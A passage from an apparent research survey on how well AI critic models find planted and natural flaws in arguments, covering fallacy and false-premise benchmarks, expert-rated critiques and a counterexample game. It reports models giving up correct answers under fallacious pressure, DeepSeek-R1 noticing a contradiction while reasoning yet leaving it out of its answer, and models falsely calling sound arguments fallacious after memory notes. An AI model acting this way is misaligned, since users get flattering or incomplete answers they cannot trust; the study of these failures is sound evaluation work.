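| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 63.9% | 131 | 12 | 119 |

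The order in the last column is the reverse of the order on planted errors. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 was better at finding planted errors, but only about half as many of its complaints about the clean papers passed the panel's check. One possible reason is that the detailed prompt came from Skepthical's instructions, which cover the same four types of error that the researchers planted. A critic with these instructions may focus on those types and neglect other flaws.

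A comparison of three systems on 15 papers is too small to establish that planted benchmarks rank better critics below worse ones. Some of the remaining complaints are ambiguous, and the count gives a quibble about wording the same weight as an objection that invalidates the paper. The short prompt may have produced more quibbles. To find out, experts would have to read the 274 remaining complaints, remove the duplicates and grade the rest by severity.

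## Fallacies and false premises planted in everyday arguments

Judging a complaint about a research paper usually takes knowledge of the field. Everyday arguments about parking or business plans need much less background, and their flaws are often in the reasoning, as in many philosophical arguments. Researchers have planted fallacies (common patterns of bad reasoning) and false premises in such material. However, some tests measure whether a model gives in to a bad argument and others measure whether it objects to a bad question, so few score criticism directly.

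### Arguments written to fit a fallacy

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built LoFa, a collection of fallacious arguments for false answers to factual questions. It covers 1,952 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). For nearly every question, they produced ten arguments for a wrong answer. Each argument used a different fallacy and had to meet a written criterion. The table gives four of the criteria with examples from the oxygen question.

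| Fallacy | What the argument had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Offer the conclusion as its own evidence | Silicon is vital to the crust because it is so abundant, and it must be abundant because it is so vital |
| Equivocation | Use a word in two senses | "Abundant" comes to mean "found by itself", so oxygen bound up in rock no longer counts |
| Appeal to authority | Rely only on someone's prestige | An invented head of a geological union declares that scientists have misread the data |
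| Straw man | Distort the correct view and attack the distortion | If oxygen were so common, people would mine it like coal |

DeepSeek-R1 invented scientific-sounding "facts" to support the wrong answer, then wrote arguments that mixed them with true facts. A checking model picked the fallacy that best fitted each argument, and DeepSeek-R1 tried again if that was not the intended one. The checker agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. Its instructions only let it choose among the ten fallacies, so it could detect an argument with the wrong fallacy but not one with several.

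Each test began with the question alone. If the model answered correctly, it then saw the false claim without any support, and the test ended if it accepted the claim. If it rejected the claim, it was given up to three arguments built on the same fallacy and answered the question again after each. The score is the share of cases in which the model had not switched to the wrong answer after the third argument. An answer of "don't know" counts as resistance. The table shows results on one set of 488 questions.

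| Model | Circular reasoning | Straw man | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58% | 22% | 15% | 42% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 89% | 46% | 19% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 61% | 65% | 39% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 86% | 92% | 74% | 90% |

GPT-4 and the largest Llama model had almost the same overall score, but GPT-4 was far better against equivocation and far worse against appeals to authority. A collection with more of one fallacy than the other would have put one model well ahead. The question format also mattered. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 resisted 91% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 79%, although DeepSeek-V3 did better in the table. These are old models, and newer ones may resist better.

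The scores also depend on which model plants the flaws. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 instead of DeepSeek-R1 write the arguments, the three models they retested scored 3 to 12 percentage points higher, but their ranking stayed the same.

LoFa measures whether a model keeps a right answer, a separate skill from criticising the argument against it. In one conversation, a Llama model faced arguments that Brazil was the host of the 2022 World Cup because its football culture gave the event its soul. The model correctly replied that "host" ordinarily means the country that organises the event. After two more arguments of this kind, it agreed that Brazil was hosting "in a sense" and changed its answer from Qatar to Brazil. Its first reply would have earned full marks on a test of finding the flaw.

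A stubborn model could also score 100% by ignoring every argument. LoFa doesn't check for this by giving models sound arguments for true answers they had got wrong and seeing whether they change their minds. It also doesn't separate the effect of the fallacy from the effect of the invented facts. LoFa's expert, for example, is an invented head of a real geological union. Deferring to the head of such a union about geology is often sensible, so a model that can't look her up may be reasoning well from false information. Putting the same invented facts into a well-reasoned argument would show how much of the effect comes from them alone.

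### Objecting without being asked

A model may be able to find a false premise but not mention it unless asked. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured this gap with 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. In one kind, two stated facts contradict each other. For example, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, and a planted sentence adds that 20% are in German. The number of Spanish books is 20 or 15 depending on which figure the reader uses, and a good reply points out the conflict. In a subtler kind, the planted sentence contradicts something that follows from several premises together. The other two kinds put an error into a worked solution, and the model must then continue the solution or answer a different question about the same topic.

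Each flawed problem came in two forms, one with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows how often five of the fifteen models pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Unprompted | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest unprompted score of all fifteen models but the second-highest when told to check, so a ranking by one measure would be a poor guide to the other. The study did not measure how often models objected to the sound versions of the problems, so the higher scores in the last column may partly reflect a greater tendency to object to everything.

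Some models detected a flaw while reasoning but left it out of their answers. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem gives the amount she uses as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the contradiction while reasoning and checked it repeatedly, then ignored the fraction and answered without mentioning it. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models more for completing a task than for questioning it.

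Some models have since become much better at objecting without being prompted. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from a test made of nonsense questions that sound sensible. The 88 model configurations clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came top, and Claude models took the first eleven places. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every model accepted such questions at least half the time before the second half of 2025. The 2025 scores on flawed mathematics problems are therefore an outdated measure of what models can do, though weaker models may still notice flaws without mentioning them.

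*RPCBench* (2026) plants false premises in requests for recommendations. The main difficulty for models is noticing them. Eleven models noticed an average of 52% unprompted, but once they had noticed a false premise, most were fairly good at locating it and choosing a suitable reply.

Models still have more trouble with subtler flaws. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems edited to have missing or conflicting premises. Several models did fairly well when a number was missing, but struggled when the edit weakened a condition or disturbed a qualifier. No model was strong on all six kinds of edit. Philosophers often disagree over qualifiers, such as whether Epicurus's premise should say "can experience" or "experiences", so these weaknesses matter more for philosophy than how well models handle missing numbers.

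A false premise is also easier to miss when it supplies information needed for the answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to arithmetic problems. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, a model asked for his total takings replied that the problem gave no prices. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Four small open models flagged useful premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than irrelevant ones.

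Answering $42 is not clearly a mistake. As Madiraju acknowledges, people often accept what a questioner stipulates and work out what follows, and the models in the main experiment were not told to reject new premises. Philosophers rely on this habit whenever they ask readers to imagine a case. An unprompted objection to a stipulation can be a false alarm, so a test has to make clear which premises are open to challenge.

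In a related experiment, models judged worked solutions with a necessary step deleted and passed 78% to 99% of them. These pass rates don't necessarily show poor recall on omissions, because the models had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader who can supply the missing step may fairly accept it. The same dispute arose over the premise deleted from Epicurus's argument.

Telling a model to check does not always help, either. When Madiraju had one small model decide whether to answer, query or reject each question before responding, the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61% to 39%. This is one prompt on one model, but the prompt was reasonable, and someone might easily have adopted it without testing.

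### Sound arguments called fallacious

A model's scores on flawed arguments mean little unless it is also scored on sound ones, and an earlier conversation can affect how readily it finds fault with sound arguments. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that save notes about a user for later sessions.

In one experiment, the user complained that lenient feedback had let errors through, for instance before a failed exam, and the assistant wrote itself a note. In a new session with the note loaded, the user asked for a brief comment on an argument. Forty of the arguments were sound and covered topics from a collection of fallacies.

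Without a note, each of the five Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. The notes had only a slight effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

One of the sound arguments concerned a company's new product line. Its reasoning was that customers' preferences lay on a spectrum, so the company need not treat the matter as a binary choice and could serve existing and new customers together. Without a note, Opus 4.7 praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy. With a note about strict marking, it objected that nobody had proposed a binary choice and called the argument a straw man. The objection is not absurd, since nobody is identified as holding the rejected view. But a straw man misrepresents an opponent, and there is no opponent in this argument, so the model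 labeled a possible quibble as a serious fallacy.

If half of a set of arguments are flawed and a critic finds 80% of the flawed ones, raising its false-alarm rate from 1% to 60% cuts its precision from 99% to 57%. Even if it then found every flaw, its precision would be only about 63%. Liang and colleagues did not report whether the strict notes helped models find more real fallacies, but they found that notes from users who had asked for kindness made models less critical. Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 26.2% of fallacies with such notes and 21.0% without them.

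The evidence that the 40 arguments are sound is that two models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, judged them all to be sound. With the same prompt, they flagged 37 and 36 of 40 fallacious arguments, so they were not simply approving everything. Expert readers might still find faults in a few of the 40 arguments judged sound, but this could not explain a jump from 1% to 60% on the same arguments. Training on planted flaws raises a similar worry, because a critic that has seen mostly flawed texts may expect flaws in new ones too, much as these models did after reading a note.

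### The Ennis-Weir letter and the LSAT

Teachers have tested people with planted reasoning errors for decades. In the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test, which Robert Ennis and Eric Weir published in 1985, the test taker reads a letter to a newspaper in the fictional town of Moorburg. The letter writer wants to ban street parking between 2 and 6 a.m. and gives reasons in eight numbered paragraphs. One reason is the traffic in the afternoon rush hour, which the ban would not affect. Another is that overnight parking is undesirable because it is bad. A third is that the police chief banned parking on one street for a single night and there were no accidents.

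The test taker writes a reply that assesses each paragraph and the letter as a whole. Some paragraphs are reasonable, including one that cites the recommendations of traffic-safety and police organisations, so a test taker who criticises every paragraph loses marks. Graders can also give credit for good points that the scoring guide does not list. In these respects the test is closer to a critic model's job than LoFa is, although it has only one letter and needs trained graders.

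The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, has flaw questions in its logical reasoning sections. A typical one might present the argument that dog owners walk more than other people, so getting a dog would make an inactive person walk more. The test taker chooses among five descriptions of the error. The right one might be that keen walkers may be more likely to get dogs, a possibility the argument leaves out. A wrong one may describe a real fallacy that this argument does not commit, which penalises people who only know the names of fallacies. But test takers know that the argument has a flaw and that the answer is among the choices, so flaw questions don't measure whether they can find flaws unprompted or how often they see flaws in sound arguments.

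There is little evidence on whether either test predicts how well people reason elsewhere. Ennis and Weir based their case for validity mainly on their test's content, since there was no agreed outside measure of critical thinking to compare it with. They reported correlations above 0.8 between graders, but this agreement doesn't show that the scores predict reasoning outside the test.

The LSAT has a much longer record. Studies by the Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, have typically found a correlation of around 0.4 between LSAT scores and first-year law school grades. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two students at the same school gets better grades about 63% of the time. The link is probably stronger among all applicants, because schools admit people partly on their scores, which narrows the range of scores among their students. Law exams are timed written tests,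 so good grades are limited evidence of reasoning in ordinary life. *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, 2011) compared lawyers' LSAT scores with ratings of their work on 26 skills and found mostly weak or absent relationships.

All of these studies use the whole LSAT score, which also covers reading comprehension and other kinds of logical question. They therefore cannot show that skill at spotting planted flaws itself predicts grades. People who are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the others, so the flaw questions could correlate with grades even if they added nothing to the score's ability to predict them.

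There is less reason to expect such a pattern in models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, around the 88th percentile of test takers, but on the LoFa questions in the table above, GPT-4 gave up the right answer in 61% of cases after appeals to authority. The two tests measure different things, and a person with the same LSAT score might also yield to invented experts. Still, we can't assume from a model's LSAT score that it has the other skills that usually come with that score in people. Models may also have been trained on the Moorburg letter and many published LSAT questions with their answers.

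Researchers could follow the law school studies by scoring many critic models on planted flaws and then on natural ones. They would need more critics than most benchmarks test. If fifteen models gave a correlation of 0.4 between the two scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.76, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. With 200 models it would run from about 0.28 to 0.51, but many of those models would be closely related, so they would provide less independent evidence than 200 students.

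## How well models criticise real philosophical arguments

Comparing critics fairly on natural philosophical flaws requires arguments without planted flaws and people who can judge objections to them. Both were scarce in 2024, and the philosophers who took part in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) described language models as too servile, passive and incurious to help much with their work. Two later projects produced quantitative results. In the first, experts graded critiques of philosophical positions, and researchers measured how closely models' grades matched theirs. In the second, models had to find counterexamples to definitions.

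### How experts mark a critique

Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments, which includes the earlier examples about utilitarianism and Aunt Dahlia, has 951 critiques of 442 texts that defend a position. The topics include ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety, and the critiques are by both people and models. A few items come from LSAT questions, whose flaws are deliberate, but the researchers relied on 1,458 ratings from six experts rather than on a record of errors they had planted.

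Each rating consists of seven marks from 0 to 1, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that an AI agent with perfect memory is potentially dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless agent with perfect memory. This refutes the claim that such agents are always dangerous, so strength is high. But the text never made that claim, so centrality and the product are close to zero.

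Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a reader can tell exactly what it means. Dead weight is the share that adds nothing, and "single issue" is whether the critique keeps to one objection. The overall mark starts from the product of strength and centrality, and raters adjust it for insight, errors and padding.

The product measures whether a critique finds the flaw, as recall does, while correctness falls when the critique raises false alarms, as precision does. A single score can confuse the two. A critique that makes one decisive objection and nine bad ones normally gets the same product as one that makes only the decisive objection, but the bad objections lower its correctness and usually its overall mark. Raters give no credit for appeals to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct),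 and generally none for merely complaining that a position is unjustified.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

The argument about Aunt Dahlia shows why this marking takes expertise. It is meant as a counterexample to the principle, usually traced to David Hume, that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

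The first premise only reports a belief, so the tempting critique that it already contains an "ought" is wrong. Someone who thinks nothing is morally right or wrong could ask Aunt Dahlia for her opinion and then accept the premise. Similarly, "Aunt Dahlia believes the shop is shut" is a claim about her, not about the shop.

The better critique is that the second premise either has moral content or leaves the argument invalid. Suppose Aunt Dahlia has only three beliefs: that the shop is shut, that today is Tuesday, and that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Checking whether all her beliefs are true requires checking the third, which is the conclusion, so the premise has moral content. If the premise covers only her factual beliefs, it is purely factual, but the conclusion no longer follows.

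A defender could reply that the second premise makes no moral claim by itself, because it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. The raters evidently did not think this reply weakened the better critique much, since they gave that critique an average overall mark of 0.98.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the tempting critique an overall mark of 0.9, while the experts' average was 0.02. It praised the critique for noticing the "ought" in the first premise and judged that the critique almost completely refuted the argument. It also gave full marks for clarity and for keeping to one issue, and found nothing unnecessary. The critique is clear and concise, and it uses the vocabulary of a well-known philosophical debate, but it doesn't distinguish between stating a moral claim and reporting that someone holds it.

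### How far the experts agreed

The experts' marks are the only standard here, so their reliability matters. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a post announcing an early release, one rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Emery Cooper rated the great majority of the critiques, and other raters marked some of the same critiques without seeing her marks.

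The table compares these second raters with GPT-5, the best model in the original tests. The loss is a weighted average of the differences from Cooper's first marks, so lower is better.

| Second rater | Critiques both rated | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

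Each expert was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though Kastner's margin of error slightly overlaps GPT-5's. The experts' losses are still well above zero, so a model that judged critiques as well as they do would not get a perfect score.

The raters also tested themselves on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were to change a mark only because of an argument about the critique itself, never merely because others disagreed.

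Before the discussion, the raters' marks differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's loss on the same set was 0.169. This comparison favours the raters because each rater's marks went into the average. The separate ratings in the table above don't have this problem.

Most of the large disagreements between raters came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views on how much detail a critique needs. After discussion, any two raters were within 0.3 of each other in the vast majority of cases, which is still a wide gap when the average overall mark is a little above 0.3. But raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still largely agree on its strength.

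Three large disagreements remained, one of them about interpretation. Another concerned a text arguing that lack of money does not make people unfree, because only active interference by others can. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and objects that two people in the same state should not differ in freedom. One rater gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the others gave it 0.70 to 0.78 because they found the comparison more intuitive.

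The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Marks ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that right into account. Neither dispute comes from a mistake that more care would fix, so a planted flaw of either kind would have an unreliable label however carefully the researcher inserted it.

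The raters may also agree more than philosophers in general would, since four of the six belong to the team that built the dataset. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. A smaller worry is that models may have influenced the labels. Raters sometimes rechecked a critique because their mark differed greatly from a strong model's. This rechecking corrects an expert's error only when the model disagrees with it, so errors that the expert and the model share are more likely to remain.

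### How the models scored

Cooper and colleagues scored models in two ways. The first, which can be called the ranking loss, uses pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model prefers the critique that the expert marked lower, its loss is the difference between the expert's marks. If it rates the two equally, its loss is half that difference. Preferring the tempting critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the better one would give a loss of about 0.97, while misordering critiques that the expert marked 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02.

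The second, which can be called the marking loss, is the one in the table of second raters. It compares a model's marks with the expert's for each critique:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the difference between the two marks. When the expert gives clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the overall mark and clarity, with equal weight, because the other marks mean little for a critique that readers can't follow. Opus 4's overall mark for the tempting critique adds about 0.44 to its marking loss on that item. If Opus 4 had given the better critique 0.95, its ranking loss on the pair would have been zero.

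The simplest measure, average squared error, was a poor one. Only a few of the strongest models beat giving every critique the dataset's average mark. Rating everything near the average keeps the error low but doesn't show which objections are good.

| Model | Ranking loss | Marking loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
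| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |

Random marks gave a ranking loss of 0.173, the same as the weakest model in the table, while GPT-5's loss was 0.080. If each comparison is weighted by the gap between the expert's marks, guessing should get half the weighted total wrong, so GPT-5 got roughly a quarter wrong. The margins of error, about 0.02 for the leading models, are too wide to separate the top three.

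Newer and larger models generally did better, which Cooper and colleagues take as a sign that the measure works. The two losses can still give conflicting results. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than its predecessor but scored them less accurately. Choosing the best of several objections requires good ranking, while an editor screening papers one at a time needs accurate scores. Editors may want help with this soon, since philosophy journals already receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, according to Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*.

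Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, one with extended reasoning and one without. The ranking loss was lower with reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and equal in one, and no difference was larger than the usual margin of error. Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. They had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train it mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over.

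### Results with later models

The paper is dated September 2025 but appeared publicly only in July 2026, so its models are old. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on a larger version of the dataset, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. This dataset makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. The last 20% consists of questions about decision theory.

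On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. The other two parts contribute at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on the critiques part. Because the experts' marks are noisy, the practical ceiling is about 91 for the index and about 85 for critiques. The best models remain well below 85 on critiques, though index scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the critiques part will begin to saturate in about a year.

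The new scores can't be compared with the old losses, because the measure has changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the score for critiques is now the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that marked every critique 0.2 higher than the experts' average would still score 100. Every model also ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the new results don't show whether extended reasoning has begun to help.

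Models did far better on the decision-theory questions, where Anthropic's Fable 5 got 98% right. These 407 multiple-choice questions ask about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. Epoch AI notes that the questions have objectively correct answers. The contrast fits the explanation that models improve fastest where answers can be checked, but choosing from a few options may also be easier than marking an argument.

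Other researchers have begun to use the dataset, but their results are hard to compare. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models on up to 747 of the critiques with a new prompt, because the prompt behind the published scores has not been released. The losses it reports are meaningful only for comparing versions of a model before and after training.

All of these scores measure how well a model judges a critique that somebody else has written, but a critic model has to think of the objection on its own. In the answer-key test described earlier, models caught most of the wrong entries in a key but few of the missing ones, which shows how different the two skills can be. A model could match the experts' marks perfectly and still not notice the problem with Aunt Dahlia's second premise unless someone pointed it out.

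The dataset can also help to score critiques that models write. A second model marks each new critique using the rubric and the existing rated critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues describe the marks as fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index, which so far covers only judging. The test would have a serious weakness if the judge shared the critic's blind spots. A judge like Opus 4, for example, would reward a critic for producing the tempting objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument.

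### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models produce objections themselves. They borrowed a game that philosophy graduate students play, in which one person defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated.

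In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, six times per concept, totalling 1,200 rounds. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged the results. A valid counterexample had to be a case the definition wrongly included or left out.

To check this judge, five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) assessed 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus 4.5 games. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and the model, the model had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. These figures imply that the model accepted 88% of the counterexamples that a typical person accepted, while a typical person accepted only 47% of those the model accepted.

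Everyone agreed on the clearest cases. One definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in playing. Another definition required neighbours to live close to each other, and everyone rejected the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. It fails because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

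Disputed cases were more revealing. A later counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the ground that psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. Four of the five people thought it was not a game. Cooper and colleagues' rubric would give no credit for the appeal to experts, although how people use a word is arguably evidence of what it means.

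People also disagreed with one another. One definition of "accuse" covered any statement that someone did something wrong, and a model offered as a counterexample a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, one thought the mother was accusing her child, and one found the definition ambiguous.

Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 between a person and Opus 4.5. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples, so a judge can rank objections sensibly and still accept too many of them.

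This agreement looks much weaker than the agreement among Cooper and colleagues' raters, but the two studies measured it differently. The five people judged each counterexample with a yes or no, so a small difference of opinion about a borderline case counted as a full disagreement. They also had no long discussions to settle on a common reading, and 60 items are too few for precise figures.

### Longer definitions, fewer good objections

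Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, compared with 42–50% in the next two rounds and 17–30% from the sixth round on. Drucker and Mahowald treat these rates as upper limits because the judge was lenient. Letting the model see all the earlier rounds made no real difference.

In the 50-round games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The judge's marks for accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its marks for brevity fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The models tended to respond to each objection by adding another special case. They also responded to bad objections, which can make a definition worse. For example, a model might rewrite a definition that rightly excludes make-believe without rules so that it includes such play. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may also mistake length for quality.

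The game measures something close to precision for a critic that must raise one objection at a time. The critic was told to give a counterexample in every round, so it had to produce one even when it could find nothing wrong. A model allowed to pass might have raised far fewer false alarms in the late rounds.

Neither study can measure recall. Cooper and colleagues collected an average of two or three critiques per position and don't claim that these cover everything wrong with it, and nobody has a list of all the cases that a definition of "friend" gets wrong. A fall in valid counterexamples could therefore mean that the repairs had removed most of the flaws, or that many remained and the critic could not find them. The differences between concepts are ambiguous in the same way. Opus 4.5 judged 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" valid, but only 12% for "mistake", which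 could mean either that the definitions of "mistake" were better or that the critic was worse at attacking them.

Philosophers could help settle this by attacking the late definitions themselves. If they quickly found several distinct, valid counterexamples to the tenth definition of "mistake", they would know that the critic had missed at least that many flaws. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game, so there is no human score to compare with the models' results.

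## Whether skill at planted flaws carries over to philosophical arguments

Nobody seems to have scored the same critics on both planted and natural flaws in philosophical arguments. Until someone does, the case for expecting skill at one to carry over to the other is itself an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can make a philosophical argument worse in a way that competent readers agree is worse.
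2. Natural flaws in philosophy are also errors that competent readers can locate and agree on.
3. Planters can produce the kinds of flaw that occur naturally.
4. Planted flaws are hidden from readers in much the same way as natural ones.
5. A critic that learns to find flaws where somebody knows the answer will use the same skill where nobody does.

Therefore, critics that are good at finding planted flaws will also be good at finding natural flaws in philosophy.

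Each premise could be true of some flaws and false of others, in which case the skill would carry over only in part.

### Originals that philosophers already dispute

Planting a flaw doesn't require a sound original, which matters in philosophy because philosophers accept few arguments as sound. Ebadian and colleagues require only that the tampered version of an experiment proposal be less sound than the original in the respect they changed, and a planter working on philosophy could adopt the same rule.

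An argument that the philosopher Frank Jackson discussed in 1995 shows how this could work. Its premises are that H2O covers most of the planet and that H2O plays "the water role", meaning that it fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste and so on. Its conclusion is that water covers most of the planet. Jackson held that someone who knows both premises can work out the conclusion by reason alone, and he used this in a disputed defence of a claim about the mind.

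Suppose a planter deletes the second premise. Readers can no longer reach the conclusion by reason alone, because people had to discover that water is H2O. Jackson's opponents rely on the same point in their case against him, so both sides can accept the planter's label even if they agree on nothing else.

This works less well for subtle edits, since human checkers rejected about a third of the labels on the hardest tampered proposals. Ebadian and colleagues add that some disputes about experimental design can't be settled on paper, so researchers might have to run both versions and compare the results. Philosophers don't have that option. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for deleted steps and broken inferences, but doubtful for small changes to a debatable claim.

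### Flaws without an agreed location

Natural flaws in philosophical arguments are often contested premises, and philosophers may disagree about which premise is at fault. Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is a good example.

Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white screen she learns everything that physical science can teach about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* sets out the argument in steps like these:

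1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. She lacks some knowledge about colour vision before her release.
4. So there are facts about colour vision that she does not know.
5. So there are non-physical facts about colour vision.

Line 5 follows from lines 2 and 4, so physicalists have to reject something earlier. They disagree about what to reject.

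| Where the argument fails | The physicalist's reason |
|---|---|
| The step from 1 to 2 | Some physical facts can't be learned from lectures in black and white |
| Line 3 | Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no knowledge of facts |
| The step from 3 to 4 | Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way |

Most physicalists choose the last option. They often compare Mary with someone like John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He knows that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises that he himself is there, he gains new knowledge, but many philosophers would insist that he has not learned a new fact.

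Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism. He thinks that having a sensory experience is only representing the world in a certain way, so he denies that Mary learns new truths, but he accepts that she gains abilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, it is unclear why his view of experience leads him to the claim about abilities, since he could have held that she learns nothing at all. The article lists nine disputed assumptions behind the argument. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, still defend the argument.

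If a researcher used Jackson's retraction as the ground truth, a critic that attacked the step from line 3 to line 4, as most physicalists do, would be marked wrong, and so would a critic that agreed with Chalmers and found no flaw. Jackson's change of mind is some evidence that the argument has a flaw, but it does not establish where the flaw is.

The dispute over Epicurus's first premise is similar. In one translation of the letter, he writes that "all good and evil lie in sensation". Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, discusses three ways to build an argument on this idea:

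- Fred Feldman takes it to mean that nothing is bad in itself for a person unless it involves pain. The argument is then invalid, because it shows only that death is not bad in itself. Death could still be bad in comparison with a longer and more pleasant life.
- Stephen Rosenbaum defends Epicurus by holding that losing good years is bad for people only if they can experience the loss. This blocks the objection, but Voorhoeve finds the added claim implausible.
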